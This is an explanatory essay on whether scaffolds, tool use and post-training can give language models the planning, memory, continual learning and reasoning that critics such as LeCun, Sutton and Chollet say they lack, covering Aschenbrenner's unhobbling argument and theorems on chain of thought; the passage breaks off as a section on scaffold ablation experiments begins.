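# Can scaffolding, tools and post-training supply what skeptics say AI models lack?

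## What skeptics say is missing and what can be added

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that continue text. The products people use add further training, search tools, files of notes, and code that runs the network repeatedly until a job ends. Critics of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) say the networks lack parts of general intelligence, such as planning, lasting memory and the ability to learn on the job. One reply is that engineers can add those parts to an existing network. If that is right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, may not need a new kind of model, but it may need one if the additions only work around the gaps.

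### The model and its training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start random. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and have it predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text, though it can draw on a great many facts to continue a recipe or a legal brief convincingly.

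Post-training covers all the training after that. Developers may fine-tune the model on answers written by experts. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people do the grading. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can grade it by running and checking it, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and that the one score for that solution then serves as the training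 signal for every step.

Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, so a user's praise for an answer doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, in the newsletter Transformer, gives two reasons for this. Malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and new training tends to overwrite what the model learned before, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". Developers therefore retrain on old and new material together, which is slow and expensive, or attach a small set of trainable weights to the frozen model. The second method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works for small updates but poorly for large changes of skill.

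A model in use works from its frozen weights and the text in its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. Text in the window can improve the model's output without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model. The first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote one himself and showed it to the model, and its next suggestions were good. The improvement disappeared when the session ended.

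### One request, step by step

A model on its own can only output text. The scaffold, which is the code around the model, turns some of that text into action. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant which of last month's invoices are still unpaid and what they add up to. The scaffold first combines standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the request into one text for the model to read. The model writes a few lines of working, its chain of thought, and ends with a tool call, which is a short text in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs. Here, the call is for a search of the invoice folder for last month's dates. The scaffold detects the format, runs the search and adds the result to the context window. Then it runs the model again on the longer text.

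The result lists forty invoices but no payments, so the model writes a second call for the bank statement. If it gets an account name wrong, it receives an error message and corrects the call on the next pass. It uses another call to send the unpaid amounts to a calculator. When the model writes an answer with no tool call, the scaffold passes that answer to the bookkeeper and the loop stops.

Each pass runs the same frozen network, and the only thing the model has from earlier passes is text. If the history grows too long for the window, the scaffold can replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. If the bookkeeper comes back next month, the model starts with none of this history. If the scaffold saved notes, it can search them and put what it finds in the window, which is called retrieval. A chatbot that seems to remember its user may work this way. According to Transformer,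 Claude's memory of past chats is a separate database that the model can consult much like an attached file.

### What the critics find missing

Several of the skeptics helped build the field they criticize. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, and Richard Sutton won the 2024 award for helping to found reinforcement learning.

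LeCun's complaint centers on planning, which he says requires a world model, a component that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write it as M(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the state s and the action a. A system with a world model can set a goal, simulate sequences of actions, and choose the one whose predicted outcome comes closest to the goal, even in a situation nobody trained it for. LeCun tells Manyika that a "pure" language model does no search of this kind. He grants that some systems now do, using one network to generate many candidate sequences of tokens and a second to rate them and pick the best, but he says these are no longer pure language models.

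LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its abstract, which Bill Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes a predictive world model and planning at several time horizons. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a short-term memory module in this design that tracks current and predicted states and their costs. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) also listed persistent memory as a requirement and asked for systems that are controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning".

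Sutton goes further and denies that language models have a world model. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that they predict what a person would say and do not change when events turn out differently. Patel objected that a model partway through a chain of thought will notice that its approach is wrong and start over. Sutton considers this irrelevant because he means predictions about the world that can be corrected by what actually happens.

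Yoshua Bengio's concern is slow, deliberate reasoning. An older post on his blog cites tests, many of them involving reasoning, on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The post describes better retrieval and smarter prompts as short-term solutions, and argues that human-level reasoning needs additional inductive biases, which are assumptions in a learner's design that steer what it learns.

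François Chollet argues that high skill can be poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce it at any number of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for its priors (what it has before it starts), its experience, and how hard it is to generalize from them. If two systems have equal skill, the more intelligent one needed less prior knowledge and experience to reach it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that adding training data will hardly satisfy this criterion. But it also cautions that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which put the definition into practice, may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

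Sutskever makes a similar point by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

Patel's own complaint is that models lack continual learning. He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who must then play Charlie Parker from the instructions alone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Dupoux and colleagues say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts must collect new data and rebuild them. Sutton argues that the world is too big to learn in advance. Nobody can train a model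 beforehand on a particular client's habits, so an agent has to learn them as it works, and a continual learner would store them in its weights. He does not think neural networks rule this out. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Skeptics say models are unreliable, a complaint ordinary users will recognize. Sutskever describes a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. LeCun blames a long tail of less common questions. He says experts can supply training answers for common questions, but outside that range a system that looked brilliant can turn out to lack a basic concept. Gary Marcus, in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, repeats his 2018 judgment that commonsense reasoning problems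 lie essentially outside what deep learning is suited to.

For each of these complaints engineers have something to offer. The table pairs them. Some of the additions would serve in several rows.

| Component said to be missing | Who says so, and where | Addition offered in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reasoning | Bengio, on Yoshua Bengio's blog | Chain of thought, and reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in a right answer |
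| Planning | LeCun, in his 2022 position paper and in LeCun and Manyika | Many candidate sequences with a second network to choose among them; tool calls to planning software |
| World model | LeCun, in the 2022 paper; Dupoux and colleagues; Sutton, in his interview with Patel | Tool calls that carry out or simulate an action and return the result; training in interactive environments |
| Persistent memory | LeCun, in his 2024 slides; Dupoux and colleagues | Longer context windows, saved notes, retrieval, compaction |
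| Efficient acquisition of new skills | Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*; Sutskever, in his interview with Patel | In-context learning; reinforcement learning on many more kinds of task |
| Continual learning | Patel, in his essay of June 2025; Sutton and Sutskever, in the interviews | Notes and retrieval; frequent fine-tuning on data from the job |
| Reliability and common sense | LeCun, in LeCun and Manyika; Sutskever, in his interview; Marcus, on common sense | Automatic checks of the output; repeated attempts with selection; better retrieval |

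The critics know about most of the items in the right-hand column. Dupoux and colleagues say fragments of the controller they want already exist, including models that produce "thinking" tokens and models that learn when to answer immediately and when to search. They also concede that their own architecture is so far a blueprint.

### Revealing, creating and compensating

If a system scores higher after one of these additions, the addition may have revealed an ability that the weights already supported. A better prompt, or room for the model to write out its working, brought it out. Researchers call this elicitation. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a related term, "unhobbling", for removing whatever keeps a model from using an ability it has. The telltale sign of elicitation is that the same weights also produce the performance in some other way, such as under a different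 prompt or in a few out of a hundred attempts.

An addition creates an ability if the model can afterwards do something it could not have done before with any prompt or any number of attempts. Only training can do this, because it requires changing the model's weights. The model then keeps the new ability when it is used in a different scaffold.

The addition may instead compensate for an ability that the model still lacks. The calculator in the bookkeeper's case does this if the model cannot reliably add forty amounts. Transformer illustrates compensation for missing memory with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He gets things done, but only by checking his notes.

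The obvious test is to remove the addition, but the result can be ambiguous. If the model still performs well, the ability is in the weights. If performance collapses, the addition may have made up for a missing ability, or it may have been the one prompt that happened to draw out an ability the model already had. To tell which, experimenters have to try other ways of drawing out the ability or check which part of the system did the difficult step. Even then, written reasoning is hard to classify. The model writes its whole chain of thought without knowledge from an outside program, but the text stores intermediate results that the network might have no other way to keep.

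Compensating for a missing ability can also be good enough for a given purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks that models stuck without continual learning could still have a "transformational impact". Whether the model or a tool does the arithmetic matters little to someone who wants invoices checked, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the system will do on a job with no suitable tool and no notes.

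*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments in which AI models practice using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Such training may well teach a model to use Excel, but it may not give it the broader ability Chollet and Patel have in mind, which is to pick up the next program unaided. Patel remarks that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. The same training could therefore create a skill and work around a model's weakness at acquiring skills.

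## The unhobbling argument and the objection to it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for such additions in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. GPT-4 and its rivals were then the leading models. They mostly answered at once and could use only a few tools. Aschenbrenner thought they were already more capable than they looked, for reasons that come down to four premises:

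1. Pretraining gives a model a great deal of raw ability. To predict the next token well, a model has to build rich internal representations, which he thinks include complex world models.
2. By default the model can't apply much of this ability. A model that has to answer a hard math problem immediately is like a person who must say the first thing that comes to mind.
3. Simple changes release the ability, often for a small fraction of what pretraining cost. He lists RLHF, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools, longer context windows and better post-training.
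4. The constraints that remain are of the same kind. Models in 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly didn't think before answering, couldn't work alone for days, and knew nothing about the user's company.

He concludes that more changes of this sort, applied to somewhat better base models, will turn the chatbot into something like a coworker.

Most of his evidence is for the third premise. Human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as a model more than 100 times larger without it. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs, compared with 14 to 23 percent with the agent scaffold Devin. On agent tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5 percent, GPT-4 as released scored 20 percent, and GPT-4 with further post-training, tools and scaffolding scored nearly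 40 percent.

The fourth premise is weaker. Aschenbrenner's definition of unhobbling covers both unlocking latent ability and giving the model tools, and a tool may only compensate for something the model lacks. He also concedes in a footnote that models have had little chance to learn long-horizon work, because the internet has hardly any records of a person's full reasoning during a month-long project. He writes that models will need "a new kind of training" to learn the extra skills, which would mean that they don't already have all of the ability.

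### Counting progress in powers of ten

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, so that successive improvements can be added instead of multiplied. He counts each improvement as the base-10 logarithm of its factor. A tenfold improvement is one order of magnitude, a hundredfold improvement is two, and a threefold improvement is about half of one (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48).

He measures effective compute, which is the computation used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation adds one power of ten, as does a training run ten times larger. He estimates that more computation and better algorithms each add half a power of ten a year.

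| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5 to 4 powers | 2 to 3 powers |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 powers | 1 to 3 powers |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 powers | 3 to 6 powers, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | Base model to chatbot, no figure | Chatbot to agent, no figure |

The best guess is five powers of ten, or a factor of 100,000. His two yearly trends would give only four powers of ten in four years, so the guess requires somewhat faster progress than the trends imply.

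Aschenbrenner gives no overall figure for unhobbling because, as he admits, it is hard to put on this scale, and his main graph leaves it out. An unhobbling technique can be measured by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training computation that would have raised a score by the same amount, but this gain depends on the task. Aschenbrenner credits chain of thought with more than one power of ten on math and reasoning problems, and cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI that found gains of 5x to 30x, or 0.7 to 1.5 powers of ten, on many benchmarks. The hundredfold gain from RLHF was in how much raters liked the answers, which is different from solving harder problems. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes the unhobbling gains as discrete additions to the two yearly trends, and discrete jumps are hard to extrapolate with a straight line.

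Aschenbrenner does try one conversion, from thinking time to training computation. If a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amount to a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens amount to months, an increase of four powers of ten. In the board game Hex, a 2021 study found that increasing computation during play by 1.2 powers of ten could replace about one power of ten of training computation. At that rate, the longer thinking would be worth about three powers of ten of training computation, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He offers this only as a possibility if a similar rate holds elsewhere, which is a big assumption because most office work has no result as clear as a win in Hex.

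### What he expected by 2027

Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He pictured a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, reads its documents and messages, uses the same software as everyone else, and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He expected this to come from very long context that lets the model learn the background to the job, much longer thinking, and full use of a computer. He gave wide error bars and acknowledged that unhobbling might stall, leaving "merely expert chatbots".

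The main forecast is still open because its deadline is the end of 2027, but parts of it can already be checked. Longer thinking arrived within months, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *How did Leopold do?*, Jamie Harris (2026) judged in March 2026 that benchmark results had broadly met Aschenbrenner's expectations and that tool use was on track, but that the drop-in coworker had not arrived. Harris left AGI by 2027 unresolved, but thought recent gains in software engineering had made it more credible than it was six months earlier. This is a rough check, since Claude did the substantive analysis and Gemini criticized it. A second review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade,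 as clearly wrong.

An AI remote worker by 2027 wouldn't confirm the unhobbling argument's premises, because new training or a great deal of compensating software could also produce one.

### The objection

Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of problems alone and 50 percent inside a scaffold. The model may already have been able to solve the extra problems. Or the scaffold's builder may have studied the problems, noticed that they break into four stages, and written a prompt for each. In that case, a person did the hard part by finding the stages, and the model only had to complete them. On Chollet's definition, the builder's knowledge is a prior and doesn't count toward the system's intelligence.

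This dispute arose in 2024 over a result from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He combined GPT-4o with a program that runs Python code and did very well on Chollet's ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the intelligence was coming from Greenblatt. The forum writer egg syntax proposed testing this by putting a weaker model into the same scaffold. If Greenblatt supplied the intelligence, the weaker model should do equally well, but egg syntax expected it to do much worse.

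That would show that the model contributes something. It wouldn't show that the builder contributed little, since a weak model can fail with a good scaffold and a strong model may still need one. Chollet had said that if a language model reached 80 percent within a year, one would have to look at how it got there. To egg syntax, this was trying to have it both ways. Chollet's request is reasonable if the question is where the ability comes from, but a skeptic who makes it should say beforehand which methods would count.

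Trent Kannegieter's version of the objection, in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), applies even when nobody has tailored the scaffold to the test. Kannegieter argues that access to tools doesn't make a model better at judging which tool to use, when to use it, or whether to believe the result. Chain of thought has a similar problem, since the model must pick the right subquestions and answer each one correctly. The additions therefore depend on the general intelligence they are supposed to help supply. Kannegieter also rejects Aschenbrenner's starting premise that GPT-4 is comparable to a smart high schooler, arguing that a high schooler can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief.

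The argument about judgment is a good reply to anyone who thinks tools are enough by themselves. It doesn't show that training can't improve the judgment, and some of the evidence offered with it is out of date. Kannegieter pointed out that the best score on ARC in July 2024 was 43 percent, against a human average of 84. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5 percent on the original puzzles. Kannegieter also cited arithmetic with long numbers, where GPT-4's accuracy never passed 10 percent once the numbers reached five digits. A calculator fixes the answers, but that doesn't refute his claim that models never learned the rules of multiplication.

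### How the 2024 doubts fared

Other critics in 2024 thought the gap between chatbots and agents would be hard to close. They said long context windows had helped less than expected because models lost track of what they were doing partway through a job. In their view, Aschenbrenner's proposal to let a model think for millions of tokens wrongly assumed that it would stay on track.

Early attempts at scaffolding gave the skeptics some support. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, from June 2024, egg syntax wrote that many people had expected AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early scaffolds that called a model in a loop, to produce effective agents. The results were underwhelming, and difficulty with planning and novelty seemed the most likely reason. The post also reports a more hopeful explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that the models were unreliable. With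 a 5 percent chance of error at each step, a model completes 15 steps in a row 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). If errors are the whole problem, better models should solve it without any new component.

In egg syntax's view, the best evidence against general reasoning included Blocksworld, a set of planning problems about rearranging colored blocks. Models did much worse when experimenters disguised the problems by renaming the objects and actions, which suggested that they had relied on familiar examples. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, egg syntax's November 2024 follow-up, reports that the newly released o1-preview scored 97.8 percent on ordinary Blocksworld, up from a previous best of 57.6, and 52.8 percent on the disguised version, up from 4.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, since o1-preview uses far more computation on each answer, but egg syntax thought this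 mattered little when the question was whether models could reason generally at all.

In the November follow-up, egg syntax revised several forecasts from June. The estimated chance that the current architecture, with scaffolds and tools, would become able to do original AI research rose from 65 to 80 percent. The chance given to the next generation of models reaching 85 percent on ARC, with Python and a simple loop, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Another critic had doubted that longer thinking would help, but conceded the point in December 2024 after OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1.

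The doubters were therefore wrong about how long the reasoning gap would last. They were closer to right about scaffolds, because training, not scaffolding, produced the jump on Blocksworld. A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* had expected scaffolds to supply deliberate reasoning, but came to think they didn't do so easily, because written text leaves too many reasoning steps implicit for a model to learn them. Aschenbrenner deserves some credit for guessing that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their errors and make plans. It is still disputed whether that training drew out an existing ability or created a new one.

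### Where the predictions differ

Either side can explain away almost any single result. A believer in unhobbling can blame a failure on a constraint that nobody has removed yet, and a skeptic can credit a success to the builder. But the two sides should expect different answers to four questions.

One test is whether the gains carry over to unseen tasks. If an addition releases a general ability, it should help with kinds of problems that neither its builder nor the trainers had in mind. If the builder supplied what the model lacked, the gain should shrink or vanish when the tasks change and the scaffold stays the same. The test needs new kinds of tasks, because the builder's knowledge of a familiar puzzle would also help with fresh examples of it.

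Aschenbrenner expected that as models improved, they would move from individual tools to using a computer as a person does, which would leave little for a custom scaffold to do. Skeptics should expect engineers to keep writing new scaffolds for each new kind of work. If later models do manage without scaffolds, that is weaker evidence than it looks that earlier models had the ability latently, because later training may have created the ability that the scaffold used to replace. It would still count against the claim that the gap is permanent.

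The most direct test of the charge that the builder supplies the intelligence is whether models can build their own scaffolds, since that removes the human builder. It also tests Kannegieter's point about judgment, because the model has to decide which tools and stages a job needs. On the unhobbling view, a good enough model should build good scaffolds even for unfamiliar jobs. A skeptic would expect the model to copy published designs and fail where they don't fit.

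Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever employee five minutes into a new job and proposed using long context to supply the equivalent of a month's experience. He cites Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context window. But he concedes that models had no way to turn such learning into lasting skill, as people do through practice. If notes and context are enough, an agent should keep getting better at the same job over months, with less and less help. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) doubts that scaffolds can sustain this improvement, because some experience, such as putting a feature into live use, comes only from doing the work and can't be sped up. METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, and ezyang expects that trend to break once a job requires more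 context than a scaffold can provide.

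## Theorems on written steps and external memory

Mathematicians can resolve part of the dispute over deliberate reasoning. Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. Theorists study which problems a transformer can solve if it must answer immediately, and which others it can solve if it can first write intermediate steps and read them back. A proof that a transformer can't solve some problem covers every possible setting of its weights, so better training can't overturn it. These proofs are limited, however, because they describe an idealized network.

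### Why one pass is shallow

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a small network then transforms the result. Each layer processes all positions at once, but it needs the output of the layer below before it can start. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers, which developers fix before training. A longer prompt adds parallel work without increasing the number of sequential steps.

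*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that compare transformers to circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same for every input length and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Depth is the longest path from input to output. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Many gates can work at once, so a TC0 circuit finishes in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting.

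A transformer of fixed depth that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, if it rounds its numbers to roughly log n bits for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, enough to distinguish the positions. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit for networks whose precision doesn't grow with the input, as on real hardware. Such networks have no equivalent of the MAJORITY gate, and on long enough inputs they can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

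### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time, n times. The task is to name the final order. If the row starts as ABCDE and the person swaps the first and second cups, then the second and third, then the first and fifth, the row becomes BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB. The same three swaps in reverse order give CEBDA, so counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough. Tracking a coin that someone turns over n times is easier, because only the number of turns matters and a fixed-depth circuit can count them.

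Mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements of five objects S5. The word problem for S5 is to decide whether a sequence of rearrangements puts everything back where it started, and anyone who can find the final order of the cups can solve it. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n. If a fixed-depth transformer with log n bits could find the final order of the cups for every n in one pass, TC0 would contain all of NC1. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

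Logarithmic depth is enough because a circuit can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If the conjecture holds, the theorem rules out a network of fixed depth that works for every length. It doesn't rule out a model with 100 layers that follows a million swaps in one pass, so it is weaker in practice than it may sound.

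A model allowed to write out its steps can record the row after each swap. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so with 120 possible rows and 10 possible swaps, a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. After n steps, the last row written is the answer. Li and colleagues explain that writing a result back into the input resets the result's depth to zero, so the network can use all its layers for the next swap.

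Written steps help only if they contain the intermediate results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote dots instead of its working, one for each token the working would have needed, and did no better than when it answered directly. They also trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 percent, the rate expected from random guessing among five numbers. Using the intermediate results as extra training targets didn't close the gap with written steps when the models couldn't read those results back.

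For long enough inputs, then, written steps compensate for a real limit of the single pass rather than merely eliciting something it could have done anyway. This requires no outside expertise and no scaffold beyond the ordinary loop that generates text.

### How much each additional step buys

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens, plus the tokens needed to write out the answer. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules.

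The tape doesn't fit inside the network, so each token records only what the machine just did: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position. It then uses attention to find the last time the head was at that position, and reads off what the machine wrote there.

They also proved a limit in the other direction. In roughly t² + n² steps, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens, since the transformer looks back over all the earlier tokens to write each new one. The table combines these results with those of Li and colleagues.

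| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Whether the number of 1s is odd |
| A constant number, or up to about log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No known problem where the steps help |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and nothing that takes much more than n² time | The five cups |
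| A fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n | Whether one-way streets connect two places |

A short chain adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. If each step is a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains. But the number of chains doubles with each step, so this method fails once the number of steps grows in proportion to n.

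The two papers make different assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all input lengths, but let its precision grow with log n and slightly change how a standard transformer normalizes its numbers. They also assume idealized attention that gives equal weight to every position it selects and none to the others. Li and colleagues keep the precision constant and show that T written steps can imitate any circuit with T gates, one gate per token. But they allow a different network for each input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the numbers that mark each position. Neither paper shows that long chains are practical. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would be 100 million tokens.

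For chains of at least n steps, more recent work doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that raising the budget from r steps to r^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable for any ε > 0, so going from n steps to n^1.01 is enough. Earlier results had proved this only for an increase from r to about r⁹. The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify a practical one.

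### A fixed model with an external memory

These theorems assume that the text can grow without limit and that the network can read all of it, but a real model reads a window of fixed size. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that a fixed window makes the model equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, which can't run every algorithm. He asks whether an external memory removes this limit.

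Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, and left its weights alone. The memory was a dictionary that stores values under names. A short program ran the following cycle:

1. Fetch the next prompt from a memory slot called "op", and stop if the slot contains "halt".
2. Insert stored values wherever the prompt refers to them.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Find the assignments in the model's output and store them, including the next prompt.

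With this setup he simulated a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer if its tape holds a suitable description of that computer. His machine has 15 states and two symbols, and each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. The prompt for A states both outcomes and the condition for choosing between them. The program fills in the current symbol, and the model has to output the correct outcome.

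One state does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29 with random sampling turned off, and the model got each one right, which completes the proof.

Schuurmans restricted the surrounding program to operations that a finite automaton could perform, such as matching patterns, so that the program alone couldn't make the system universal. The program still keeps the tape, tracks the head, and reads and writes the symbols, while the model picks between outcomes that a person wrote in advance. Whoever fills the tape supplies the algorithm. A 29-line table could replace the model, since a Turing machine is just such a table joined to an unlimited tape.

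The result refutes the claim that a frozen model can't take part in arbitrary computation. But it is poor evidence that memory supplies general intelligence, because a system can be computationally universal with almost no intelligence. The model's role was small, yet Schuurmans reports that not every model he considered succeeded at it, and that he couldn't get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". The model he used is now several years old, so current models may not have these problems.

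*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) drops the external memory. Its proof has an unaided language model simulate a universal Turing machine through an unbounded chain of thought, using the text as a circular queue. This removes most of the surrounding program, but something must still supply the algorithm.

### What training can find

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist or, in Schuurmans's case, that suitable prompts do. They don't show that training finds such weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal caution. They also don't show that a model trained on short problems will solve long ones.

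Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a version of the cups problem when trained on worked steps by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The model has to follow a single object through a series of rearrangements, and this task is outside TC0 if the usual conjecture holds. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a problem beyond TC0.

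How well the skill extended to longer problems depended on the task. On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation takes the pointer from any given position to any other, and a model trained on short problems also solved much longer ones. With five cups, 24 different rearrangements move a cup from the second place to the fourth. Because so many rearrangements have the same effect on that cup, the network's attention spreads over irrelevant parts of the text, and the model could only solve problems up to a constant multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues extended the range by having the model write solutions at the longest length it could handle and then training it on them, which doubled the length at each stage. The result concerns a tiny network and an artificial puzzle, but it shows that a model can learn a step without being able to repeat it reliably over a long text.

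Huang and colleagues gave their model the intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually checks only the final answer, which makes the correct steps harder to find. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyze a simplified model that already has a set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. For each choice they compare two probabilities:

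ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses this skill here) / P(correct answer | it uses another)

Training reinforces the choice if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. The right skill has a clear advantage at every step when each mistake lowers the chance of a correct answer by a fixed factor. In that case, the number of training rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

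The advantage can also be very small. Suppose the model must find out which of 30 bits count toward an odd-or-even total. A chain with any wrong choice still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. For a model that starts with random choices, ρ exceeds 1 by only 1/2²⁹, about one part in 537 million, and training time grows exponentially with the number of bits, even though a transformer can easily express this problem with written steps. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are rarely this bad, because wrong steps usually do make a wrong answer more likely.

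Their last example shows how much the base model can matter. A model chooses between skill 1 and skill 2 twice in a row. Using skill 1 twice always earns the reward, using skill 2 twice earns it for half of the prompts, and mixing the two never earns it. If the model picks skill 1 with probability p, then choosing skill 1 at either step succeeds with probability p, and choosing skill 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal at p = 1/3. With the same training, a model that starts above 1/3 learns to succeed every time, while one that starts below 1/3 settles on skill 2 and succeeds on only half of the prompts, even though it could represent the perfect solution.

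## Experiments that add or remove a scaffold

Researchers use ablations to measure how much a scaffold helps a real model, which can't be determined from proofs about idealized networks. They give the same model the same tasks with and without one part of the system, and attribute the difference in scores to that part. A model with no scaffold can't open a file or run a program, so most recent experiments swap one scaffold for another.

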